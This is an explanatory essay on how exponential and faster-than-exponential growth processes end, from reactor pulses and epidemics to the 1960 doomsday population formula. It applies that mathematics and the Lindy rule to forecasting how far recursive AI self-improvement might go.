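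These end points come from models that treat the atmosphere as a single column of air. Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023), in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, simulated the change with a three-dimensional climate model, and the simulated climate also settled into a hot, stable state. To make the calculation feasible, they removed the ocean after only 10 to 15 metres of it had evaporated, so their result is better evidence that the climate stabilises at a high temperature than of what that temperature would be.

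Heating restores the brake on this planet, as it does in a star's core. The star then burns helium steadily, but the planet's temperature stabilizes only after it has lost its oceans and become hot enough to kill everything on it.

### Brakes that people apply

Growth can also prompt people to stop it. During an epidemic, people who hear of crowded hospitals may stay at home, and governments may close schools. These responses lower the reproduction number before the disease runs out of people to infect, as may have happened in Manaus.

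The response lags behind the growth because people react to what they can see. Suppose infections double every three days, patients enter hospital 12 days after infection, and people change their behaviour only when admissions reach an alarming level. By the time they respond, infections have grown 16-fold since those patients were infected. If infections doubled every 12 days, the same delay would allow only a twofold increase. In general, the quantity grows during the delay by a factor of two to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time.

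People also relax once the danger seems to have passed. If they return to normal behavior while many are still susceptible, infections can rise again, much as a reactor can restart when its fuel cools. If people repeatedly become more cautious and then relax, infections can come in waves, or the reproduction number can stay close to one for months.

Stock exchanges decide in advance how large a fall in prices will halt trading. Falling prices can lead to further falls, because they force investors who bought shares with borrowed money to sell. After the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 23 per cent in a day, US regulators introduced automatic trading halts. Under the present rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13 per cent fall stops it again, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day. The 7 per cent rule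 halted trading four times in March 2020.

A trading halt gives people time to think, but the selling can get worse if investors expect one. In January 2016, China began pausing stock trading after a 5 per cent fall and closing the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On the fourth day of the new rules, the market hit both limits and closed within half an hour of opening. Many observers blamed investors rushing to sell while they still could, and regulators suspended the scheme that night.

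Brakes of this kind work only if someone notices the growth and has the power and the will to stop it. The same would be true of proposed laws to limit AI development.

### How far each process grew

The table compares these processes by their headroom, meaning how far below its ceiling each one started. The last two columns give the approximate headroom as a factor and in doublings. For quantities that rise and then fall, the peak is treated as the ceiling.

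| Process | What stopped the growth | How late the brake acted | Growth first | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria short of one nutrient | The nutrient ran out | Almost full speed until the last doubling | 8- to 14-fold before slowing | 3–4 |
| Reindeer on St Matthew | A severe winter, probably worsened by overgrazing | About four years past the estimated safe limit | 200-fold | 8 |
| Epidemic with an R0 of 2, from one case in a city of a million | Too few susceptible people | Gradual, but total infections overshoot from 50% to 80% | 150,000-fold in people infected at once | 17 |
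| PCR, from about 1,000 molecules | Probably a shortage of primers | Gradual, over several cycles | About a billion-fold | 30 |
| Reactor pulse, from 100 watts | Hot fuel | Fuel warms by twice the amount needed | 3 million-fold in power | 21–22 |
| Small laser, from quantum noise | Too few excited atoms | Slight lag, causing spikes | Roughly 10 billion-fold | 33 |
| Helium flash | Expansion of the core | Disabled until the core stopped being degenerate | 10¹⁸-fold in power | 60 |
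| Hiroshima bomb, from one fission | Expansion of the core | Negligible until the last few generations | 3 × 10²⁴-fold in total fissions | 81 |
| Runaway greenhouse on Earth | Infrared glow from a very hot surface | Disabled until far above the boiling point of water | 100,000-fold in water vapour | 17 |

The figures depend partly on where the counting starts and which quantity is counted. A reactor pulse that began at 10 watts would show three more doublings but end at the same temperature. The greenhouse planet's vapour increases 100,000-fold, while its surface temperature, in kelvin, rises only about fivefold. The figures exclude trading halts and changes in behaviour because people can choose where to apply them.

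Even allowing for this, the range is enormous. All nine processes stopped growing, so the fact that growth must end doesn't help to distinguish a headroom of ten from one of 10²⁴. The headroom depended on particular features of each process, such as how much reactivity a degree of warming removes or how fast a core can expand. Changing one of those features could change the headroom greatly, even with the same fuel. Recursive self-improvement must have a brake too, but we would need to know what it is to tell whether it lies just ahead or dozens of doublings away.

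## Growth faster than exponential, and how it ends

Most of the processes described so far start out growing at a constant rate and slow down later, but the helium flash's growth rate rises as the core heats up.

Recursive self-improvement could behave the same way if better AI systems made each round of research faster or more productive. The simplest formulas for such growth reach infinity on a particular date. Something has to interrupt the growth before then, but the formulas do not show what.

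### How a formula reaches infinity

A small change to the equation for exponential growth lets the growth rate vary with size:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the growing quantity and k is a constant. If p is one, this is ordinary exponential growth. If p is between zero and one, the growth rate falls as A rises, though A still grows without limit. If p is above one, the growth rate rises with A, and growth is hyperbolic. Starting from A = 1, the solution is then:

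A(t) = (1 − t/t*)^(−1/(p−1)), where t* = 1/((p−1)k)

As t approaches t*, the bracket shrinks to zero and A passes every finite number. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

If k is 0.693 a year and p is 1, A doubles every year. If p is 1.5 instead, the first doubling takes about ten months, the second seven and the third five. Each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only 2.89 years in total.

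| Level reached | Exponential growth (p = 1) | Hyperbolic growth (p = 1.5) | Time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 years | 2.79 years | 33 days |
| 1 million | 20 years | 2.88 years | 25 hours |
| 1 billion | 30 years | 2.89 years | 48 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 40 years | 2.89 years | 91 seconds |

Raising the ceiling from a thousand to a trillion delays the end of exponential growth by 30 years, but it delays the end of this hyperbolic growth by only 33 days. Someone who knew the formula could therefore predict quite accurately when growth would end without knowing how high it would go. The date depends much more on p than on the ceiling. The singularity comes after 3.6 years if p is 1.4, and after more than 14 years if p is 1.1.

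Adding Verhulst's bracket, (1 − A/L), turns the curve into an S-curve, but it gives less warning of levelling off than the logistic, whose growth rate falls from the start. With p at 1.5, the growth rate rises until A reaches a third of its ceiling, and the inflection point comes at 60 per cent. If the ceiling is a million, A takes only about two days to go from a third of the ceiling to 90 per cent.

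### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The most famous forecast of this kind was about human population. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) noted that a larger animal population usually means more competition for food, which slows growth. They suggested that people might be an exception because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might then be better at overcoming natural limits, and so grow faster.

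They collected 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and fitted this formula:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula corresponds to a p of about 2.01 and reaches infinity at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026. It typically missed the historical estimates by about 7 per cent, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that their readers' great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They also calculated that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years.

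Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected a singularity and used the joke to draw attention to the need for feedback that would control population. The 1960 paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children.

The table compares the formula's values with the actual figures. The actual figures for 1960 and 1980 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones come from UN estimates.

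| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Mid-2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, more than 30 years after the forecast and halfway to the predicted date. But the growth rate had already peaked in 1963, at just over 2 per cent a year, and by 2020 it had fallen below 1 per cent, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026) in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*.

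The growth rate dropped below the forecast about 15 years before the population did. The formula implies that the population should grow each year by 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 2.1 per cent in 1980, but Kremer's figures show average growth of 1.8 per cent in the decade that followed.

### Why population growth slowed

Famine did not slow population growth. Death rates fell over the period and people lived longer, but birth rates fell faster. Women had an average of about five children in the early 1960s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that the figure had fallen to about 2.2 or lower by 2026, according to Red Star News (2026). That is close to the family size that von Foerster and colleagues wanted their peoplo-stat to bring about, but it happened without central control.

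Kremer offers an explanation for both the long acceleration and the slowdown. His model starts with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Since everyone can use an idea without using it up, technology improves at a rate proportional to the total population. The second, from the economist Thomas Malthus, is that populations grow to the limit of their food supply. When better technology raises incomes, the population grows until incomes fall back to where they were.

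Together, the assumptions make the growth rate of the population proportional to its size. This gives a p of two, almost exactly what von Foerster and colleagues had found. Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with an annual growth rate about half a percentage point higher, and this relationship explained 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. Under exponential growth, the growth rate would not depend on population size. The estimates for early periods are rough because they rest on archaeology, but Kremer got nearly the same result using only the data after 200 BC. He also found that, among societies isolated from one another, those that began with more people developed technology faster.

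The simple model assumes that population catches up with technology at once, but Kremer's fuller version does not. People can only have children so fast, so as technology accelerates, population eventually fails to keep up and incomes rise for good. Above a certain income, people tend to have fewer children, perhaps because education matters more and childcare costs more in lost wages. Population growth then slows. Growth therefore produces its own brake, as a reactor does when it heats up, although technology can continue to improve after population levels off.

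Income is probably not the whole explanation. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that recent declines in fertility have been increasingly concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated people. The cause of the decline also affects when the population will peak and at what size. The UN (2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's model projects one of 9 billion in 2056.

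Even if people had wanted ever larger families, the formula would have failed. It implies that the population doubles in about half the time remaining before the singularity. In 2020, that would have meant doubling in three and a half years, but babies take much longer than that to become parents.

### Solomonoff's artificial scientists

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, applied similar mathematics to machines in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He noted that the cost of computing was halving about every four years, and assumed that the pace depended on the number of computer scientists. If there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, the total would double and costs would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then make more artificial scientists affordable, and they would cut costs faster still.

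In his equations, once artificial scientists greatly outnumber human ones, the research community grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size. The date of the singularity depends on spending. If one year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as much capacity as the whole human community has, the singularity comes after about five years. With a hundredth of that budget, it comes after about 21 years.

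Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down. The critical assumption was that computing costs could keep falling, which had so far required radically new technologies, such as transistors and then integrated circuits. He still wrote that the research community could plausibly grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a simplified version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to make computers faster, and the first doubling in speed takes two years. These systems now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. The total time approaches four years, by which point speed would have doubled infinitely many times.

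### The time it takes to go around the loop

The equation dA/dt = kA^p assumes that every improvement, however small, immediately speeds up further improvement. But people or machines have to design, train and deploy an AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord shows that this delay, the generation time, changes what kinds of growth are possible.

If p is 2, k is one per year and A starts at 1, the continuous equation diverges after exactly one year. If improvements instead arrive only at the end of each year, when A increases by A², then A is 2 after one year. It then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. A still grows extraordinarily fast, but it is finite on every date. The same is true for any fixed generation time, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before a given date and each adds a finite amount.

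A continuous equation can be a good approximation while the doubling time is much longer than the generation time. It fails once the doubling time shrinks to about the generation time, which always happens before a singularity if the generation time has a minimum.

Ord proves that a process that advances in rounds has a singularity only if it meets two conditions. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and A must eventually exceed every finite level. Solomonoff's example meets both. Generation times can shrink towards zero and still fail the first condition. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total passes ten years after about 12,000 rounds and keeps rising without limit. Such a process has no singularity, however much each round adds.

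Two of Ord's examples show how little the size of each gain matters to this result. In one, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, the *n*th round takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01 years, and adds only 1/*n* to A. Only the second process has a singularity, about a century after it begins. But if both start at A = 1, the first reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years, while the second takes a million rounds, and more than 13 years, to grow about 15-fold.

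So knowing whether a process has a singularity is very little help in predicting how far it will get before it meets a real limit. Ord acknowledges that the distinction depends on behaviour at infinity and might not carry over to a finite world. The theorem is more useful for understanding speed. Larger gains per round can make growth very fast, but growth can accelerate without limit in a finite time only if the rounds also keep getting shorter.

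Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which AI systems contribute to research only after a deployment delay. Under one set of estimates for how quickly research gets harder, capability becomes infinite after about 17 months if there is no delay, but it never does with any fixed delay. If the delay is three months, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a system that had improved 100-fold would take about 6.4 months to reach 10,000-fold and about another 6.4 months to reach 100 million-fold. The proof does not cover systems in which some improvements bypass the delay.

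Even without a delay, the date of a singularity could be hard to predict. Li and colleagues also model improvements that arrive at random times. If each improvement raises capability by 1 per cent, the singularity almost always comes between 15 and 18 months after the start. If each one doubles capability, the range is roughly 10 to 32 months, because a few unusually short or long waits make a large difference. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

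### Accelerating without a singularity

Growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. One continuous example is dA/dt = A log A, which makes the logarithm of A grow exponentially. Ord suggests it could describe a population of AI researchers if each became slightly more productive as their number grew. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who did most to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, favoured this equation over ones that reach infinity in a finite time. He found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

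In continuous equations, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, but only in a narrow range of cases. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, however, growth faster than exponential never reaches a singularity.

Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of an approaching singularity. Suppose an AI system improves by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continues, the system is about 310 times better after a year, but it never reaches infinity. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out a singularity unless we already know the form of the equation. He recommends tracking generation times directly, and suggests governments might require AI companies to report them.

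### The phases of an intelligence explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but this probably offers only limited gains while the model itself stays the same. Improving the main phase of a model's training takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. AI might greatly shorten all of these times, but each probably has some minimum.

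If each round multiplies capability by a similar factor, Ord expects growth to pass through four phases:

1. Human researchers do nearly all the work, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and capability grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens like a logistic.

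A hyperbola might fit the second phase well and still predict the third badly. Suppose each round doubles capability, the first round takes a year, and each later round is 10 per cent shorter than the one before. With no minimum round length, infinitely many rounds would be over in ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the acceleration stops after about nine years and two months, and capability then doubles every month. By the ten-year mark, it has doubled 33 times, growing about 8.6 billion-fold.

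The fourth phase needs a separate cause, because in the usual power-law equations diminishing returns can slow growth but never stop it. Ord attributes this to the simplicity of the formula. Adding a damping term that eventually cancels the growth produces a plateau. The plateau's height depends on what the term represents, such as a shortage of training data or the difficulty of managing an increasingly complex system.

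A minimum generation time also makes the timing of the plateau depend on the height of the ceiling. If rounds could keep getting shorter, a ceiling a thousand times higher would hardly delay the plateau, but if each round took a month and doubled capability, the delay would be about ten months.

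## Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

The height of a plateau depends on the damping, which is usually weakest early on, when a forecast would be most useful. Small errors in the data can hide weak damping, and in some processes there is no damping to measure until growth is about to slow.

### The damping function

Any S-curve of the kind described so far fits one equation:

dy/dt = k H(y) y

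The damping function, H(y), is the fraction of the initial growth rate, k, that remains when the quantity reaches y. It falls from one at the start to zero at the ceiling, L. The inflection point is where yH(y) is largest.

In Verhulst's logistic equation, H(y) = 1 − y/L. The table applies this equation to the flask of bacteria, whose cells double every 20 minutes at first.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate remaining | Doubling time at that moment | Headroom |
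|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 20 min 1 s | 1,000 |
| 1% | 99% | 20 min 12 s | 100 |
| 10% | 90% | 22 min 13 s | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 40 min | 2 |

When a population is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, it can still grow a hundredfold, and its growth rate has fallen by only 1 per cent. Suppose the flask holds 10 billion cells. The doubling time is 20 minutes and 12 seconds if the ceiling is a trillion cells, and only 11 seconds shorter if the ceiling is ten trillion.

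A logistic curve has three unknowns (the growth rate, the ceiling and the starting level), so three exact counts, even early ones, are enough to calculate the ceiling. For a flask that starts with a thousand cells and has a ceiling of a trillion, exact counts after six, seven and eight hours give the right answer. But if the last count is 1 per cent too low, the calculated ceiling is about 560 billion. If it is 1 per cent too high, the calculated ceiling is 4.6 trillion, and if it is 2 per cent too high, the calculation gives no ceiling, because the percentage growth per hour seems to be rising.

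More counts help if their errors are independent, because the errors then tend to cancel out. Errors that drift in one direction do not.

### Curves that match until halfway

All this assumes that the curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which even perfect data would not help:

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

The function H takes the smaller of the two values in the bracket. Below half the ceiling, that value is 1, so there is no damping and growth is exactly exponential. Above half the ceiling, H falls linearly to zero. Damping begins at the inflection point, so the curve shows no sign of it beforehand.

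Two logistic processes with the same k and the same starting level, one with a ceiling of a trillion and the other with a ceiling of a quadrillion, would produce almost identical data while both were far below a trillion. A model's parameter is identifiable if infinitely many perfect observations would determine its value. The ceiling L is identifiable even from early data, because the two curves differ slightly from the start. But it is only weakly identifiable, because the difference is so small that a little noise ruins the estimate.

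Some real processes come close to this example. Bacteria short of a single nutrient grow at almost full speed until the last doubling, and the Hiroshima bomb's chain reaction hardly slowed until its last few generations. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to early data from either would get an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate would come from the choice of curve, not from the data. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

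Even data that extend to the inflection point may not reveal the ceiling. In another of their examples, four curves are identical up to that point and then slow down at different rates, reaching ceilings that range from 1.33 to 2 times the level at the inflection point.

The people who drive the early part of a process can also differ from those who drive the late part. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population split into a small group, with 10 per cent of the people, and a large group with the rest. In one epidemic, most of the large group was immune, so only about 25 per cent of the whole population could catch the disease. In the other, 99 per cent could catch it, but people in the large group took ten days to become infectious. The case counts were indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverged sharply. New technologies may spread in a similar way if the enthusiasts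 who buy first behave differently from the majority who buy later.

### Where fitted curves put the ceiling

Sandberg and colleagues ran a simulation 500 times to see how well a forecaster using the right kind of curve could estimate its ceiling. Each run took five noisy measurements from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last at 27 per cent of the ceiling. They estimated the ceiling by starting with a range of possible values and giving more weight to those that fitted the measurements better. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known.

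These averages are weak evidence that five early measurements can locate a ceiling. The method began by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so a forecaster who ignored the measurements would have estimated 1. The noise was also about as large as the third measurement and larger than the first two. Sandberg and colleagues note that the uncertainty in any single run is far larger than a reader would guess from the averages. The simulation does show that knowing the growth rate can remove a downward bias.

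They also fitted logistic curves repeatedly to a simulated epidemic as new cases came in. Until the real inflection point, around day 20, the fits kept placing it close to the day of the forecast. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, so these fits kept predicting a ceiling of about twice the current level. Someone who repeated the exercise regularly could therefore keep announcing that growth was about to slow, as forecasters of oil production have done for decades.

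With no other information, twice the present level is a defensible guess for the ceiling, but Sandberg and colleagues have often seen much higher ceilings. They suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound. If damping acts strongly at first, however, the fitted ceiling is more likely to be too high.

### The most that early data could show

Better statistical methods can help only up to a limit set by the data's Fisher information, which measures how much the observations can reveal about an unknown number. The more a small change in that number would lower the probability of the observations, the higher the Fisher information. By the Cramér–Rao bound, any estimate that is right on average has a variance (average squared error) of at least one divided by the Fisher information.

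Baek and colleagues worked out this limit for the SIR model of epidemics and for the Bass model, in which customers buy a new product partly because others have bought it. In both, the final total depends on a number N. For a product, N is everyone who will eventually buy it. For an epidemic, it is the number of susceptible people whose infections would show up in the records. After m cases or purchases, the Fisher information about N is proportional to m³/N⁴. Ignoring constant factors, the typical error in N, as a fraction of N, is then at least:

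N / m^(3/2)

This falls to one, meaning an error as large as N itself, when m reaches N^(2/3).

Comparing the slowdown with the random noise in the data shows where the two-thirds power comes from. After m cases, the growth rate has fallen by a fraction of roughly m/N. Because cases arrive at random, m cases determine the growth rate only to within a fraction of about 1/√m. The slowdown becomes visible when m/N exceeds 1/√m, which happens when m passes N^(2/3).

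Suppose N is a million and cases double every three days, starting from one. The table again ignores constant factors:

| Day | Cases so far | How much growth has slowed | Precision of the measured growth rate | Smallest typical error in N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.01% | 10% | 1,000 times N |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 32 times N |
| 40 | 10,000 | 1% | 1% | N |
| 50 | 100,000 | 10% | 0.3% | 3% of N |

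On a logistic curve, new cases would peak on about day 60. The total would reach N^(2/3) on about day 40, because exponential growth takes two-thirds as long to reach N^(2/3) as to reach N. Before then, the data cannot give even a rough estimate of N. By day 50, with nine-tenths of the cases still to come, they could give a good one.

That rapid improvement depends on having the right model. If the damping followed Sandberg and colleagues' example instead, the data would contain no information about N until day 57, the day of the peak. The theorem also makes forecasting easier by assuming exact case counts and known rates of infection and recovery. Baek and colleagues add that the figure of two-thirds holds strictly only as N becomes very large, and they conclude that, in general, N becomes clear late.

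One exception is a product that many people buy without copying anyone. Its early sales depend directly on the number of potential customers, so N becomes clear sooner. Growth rates are also much easier to learn than N. In the SIR model, the number of cases needed to estimate the infection rate does not depend on the size of the population.

Baek and colleagues checked the theory against US records of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of their fits missed its height by more than 50 per cent. At the peak, about 40 per cent still did. When they supplied the value of N calculated from the whole season, almost 90 per cent of the fits were within 50 per cent of the peak's height by the two-thirds mark. The main problem was therefore uncertainty about N, whose value nobody could have known at the time.

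The uncertainty also affects decisions. Suppose a government can stop an epidemic at a fixed cost that is worth paying only if the epidemic would otherwise grow large. Baek and colleagues prove that any policy based on case counts alone can do worse than the best choice by the equivalent of around N^(2/3) infections, or about 10,000 when N is a million.

### Information from outside the curve

A forecaster who cannot find the ceiling in the growth data may find it elsewhere. Some processes have an obvious upper limit. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, though it may stop well short of that. An AI model cannot score more than 100 per cent on a test, but this is a limit of the test, not of the model's ability. One group that studied COVID-19 proposed that forecasts become reliable once cases pass a third of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that this only helps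 people who already know the ceiling from another source, and that the group's own estimates were much too low.

Knowing what stops a process is more useful than early data for predicting its ceiling. Before a research reactor's pulse begins, engineers can predict how hot the fuel will get because they know what stops the pulse. For recursive self-improvement, this would mean directly studying what might stop it, such as the supply of chips or the growing difficulty of research.

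Separate measurements can also reveal a ceiling that the growth curve does not yet show. In an epidemic, N is often uncertain because nobody knows what share of infections the official figures are missing. Testing a random sample of people shows how many have had the disease. For this to work, Baek and colleagues calculate, the number of people tested multiplied by the number of recorded cases must be well above N. If N were a million, a forecaster with 1,000 recorded cases would need to test several thousand people, and could then estimate N around day 30 instead of day 40. The tests would have to be very accurate, because only one person in a thousand would have been infected by then, and a test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of healthy people would produce ten false positives for every true one.

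Baek and colleagues also describe a method they used to forecast COVID-19 in US counties. They estimated N in places that had already passed their peak and used the results to predict N in similar places at an earlier stage, which greatly reduced the errors in early forecasts. The method requires comparable cases that have already levelled off, and nobody has yet seen recursive self-improvement from start to finish.

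### The Lindy rule

Even when nobody understands the mechanism behind a trend, the trend's age may help predict how long it will last. According to the Lindy rule, the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a precise version. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and assumed that he had come at a random moment in its existence. That gave a 50 per cent chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. If so, it would last for between a third of its present age and three times its present age, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. More generally, under Gott's rule the chance that something will last for at least Y times its present age again is:

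1/(1 + Y)

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander applies the rule to AI. He dates the current period of rapid improvement from 2019, seven years before he was writing. By the rule, the trend then has a 78 per cent chance of lasting at least two more years. Alexander thinks the best way to forecast a process is to understand it, and he offers the rule as a default for people who treat AI as a black box. He challenges those who expect progress to flatten soon to explain why they depart from that default.

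Seven more years is the rule's median forecast for the trend, although Alexander writes at one point that the trend should continue that long "on average". The mean is infinite, because the chance of a very long future falls so slowly as its length increases. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the median and the mean cannot both equal the present age. If the mean were seven years, the median would be only 2.9 years, and the trend would have about a 40 per cent chance of ending within two years.

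Ord also gives a better argument for the rule than Gott's. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year the trend survives is evidence that the chance is low, so the trend's expected remaining life gets longer even though it has not become sturdier. If every possible chance up to some maximum is equally likely at first, the result approaches Gott's formula. The argument fails if the risk rises exponentially with age, as it does for adult humans. A trend that uses up a limited supply ever faster might face a risk like that.

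Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objects that Gott's reasoning fails once you know something's age. Learning the age rules out all shorter lifetimes but should not otherwise change your expectations. Gott's rule gives a 50-year-old woman a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves concludes that the rule is reasonable only when you know of no timescale relevant to the process. People who study AI know of some, such as how long it takes to build a data centre.

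Gott's predictions have a good record, but their ranges are very wide. His 95 per cent range for how much longer something will last runs from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. He applied it to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared in 1993, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within the range. Caves argues that anyone could succeed with ranges that wide. Ord explains how the rule can be right about as often as claimed and still be a poor guide. If you predicted every year that each person would live as long again as they already had, half of your predictions would be too low and half too high. But you would predict five more years for a five-year-old and 80 more for an 80-year-old.

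The answer also depends on the start date used. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a companion essay, estimates that the next breakthrough as important as the transformer is nine years away, because the transformer appeared nine years ago. The chance of the present trend ending within two years would be 18 per cent if the trend is dated from the transformer, but 50 per cent if it is dated from the first reasoning models, in 2024.

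Even if the rule gave the right date, we would learn little about the ceiling from it. If AI capability doubled every year, seven more years would multiply it by 128. But the rule also gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 63 more years, enough to multiply it by about 9 × 10¹⁸.

Applying the rule to the level of capability instead of its age would give a median ceiling of twice the present level. Sandberg and colleagues explain that Gott's argument does not justify this, because the present level would have to be equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the ceiling, and an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top. The flask of bacteria takes more than nine hours to reach a quarter of its ceiling, and then only about an hour to reach three-quarters.

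## How forecasts of ceilings have fared

Forecasters have been fitting S-curves to real trends for more than a century, and enough time has passed to check many of their predictions. Most of the famous ones put the ceiling too low, though some trends stopped well before the experts expected. Nobody keeps a complete tally, and people retell the spectacular failures more often than the forecasts that were about right, so these cases are better evidence of why forecasts fail than of how often they fail.

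### The population of the United States

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910. The curve levelled off at 197 million people. They arrived at Verhulst's equation without knowing of his work, according to Shulman's *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (1997).

In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) compared the curve with the next three censuses. It was 1.6 per cent too high for 1920, 0.3 per cent too low for 1930 and 3.7 per cent too high for 1940. They did not know whether the 1940 error was temporary or the start of a new trend, but they fitted a second curve that included the new data and had a lower ceiling of 184 million.

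| Year | First curve (millions) | Second curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | – | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | – | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | – | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |
| Ceiling | 197.3 | 184.0 | – |

The population passed the first ceiling in the late 1960s. According to The Washington Times (2026), it was 341.8 million by July 2025, which is 73 per cent above that ceiling.

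Birth rates were low in the 1930s because of the Depression, and Congress had restricted immigration in the 1920s. But the baby boom began soon after the second forecast, and Congress relaxed the immigration rules in 1965. Pearl and Reed had always said that their curve would hold only without a "cataclysmic alteration" in conditions, including economic and social ones. This caveat made the forecast hard to refute, because a forecaster can blame almost any miss on changed conditions.

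In the early 1930s the demographers Warren Thompson and Pascal Whelpton looked at births and deaths separately, but this did not help either. Their middle estimate was that the population would probably never exceed 156 million. They understood the mechanism but did not foresee how birth rates would change.

The first curve's good record up to 1930 was weak evidence for its ceiling. Its inflection point fell in 1914, only four years after the last census Pearl and Reed had used. A logistic curve is almost straight around that point, so curves with different ceilings can give similar forecasts for decades. *U.S. Population Data*, a teaching handout, fits a logistic to the censuses up to 2000 and gets a ceiling of 442.5 million. But that curve starts with 7.8 million people in 1790, almost twice the census count, which suggests no single logistic describes the whole period well.

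Forecasts for the whole world have also been too low. The population passed each ceiling that Pearl and others proposed, according to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*. A recent model in *Footprints to singularity* gave an 80 per cent chance that the population would peak between 2018 and 2023, at 7.2 to 7.6 billion. The population is already well above that range and still growing.

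### Sales of new products

Companies often use the Bass model to estimate how many people will eventually buy a new product. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) noticed that the estimate of this ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already bought. They refitted the model to 12 innovations, adding later data a little at a time. On average, when the number of buyers so far rose by 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 per cent.

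Van den Bulte and Lilien also ran simulations in which the Bass model was exactly right, and found much the same drift. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling could be 20 per cent too low. The errors were larger when the data were noisy, observations were few, or sales were further from the ceiling. So changed conditions cannot explain all such failures, because the fitting method alone can make the estimated ceiling too low.

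### Solar power

In 2009 the International Energy Agency projected that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. The agency's later projections started from a higher level but kept showing annual installations levelling off or falling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists these projections among cases where experts forecast the flattening of an S-curve too early. It also lists the UN's projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline flattening out while it continued at the same pace.

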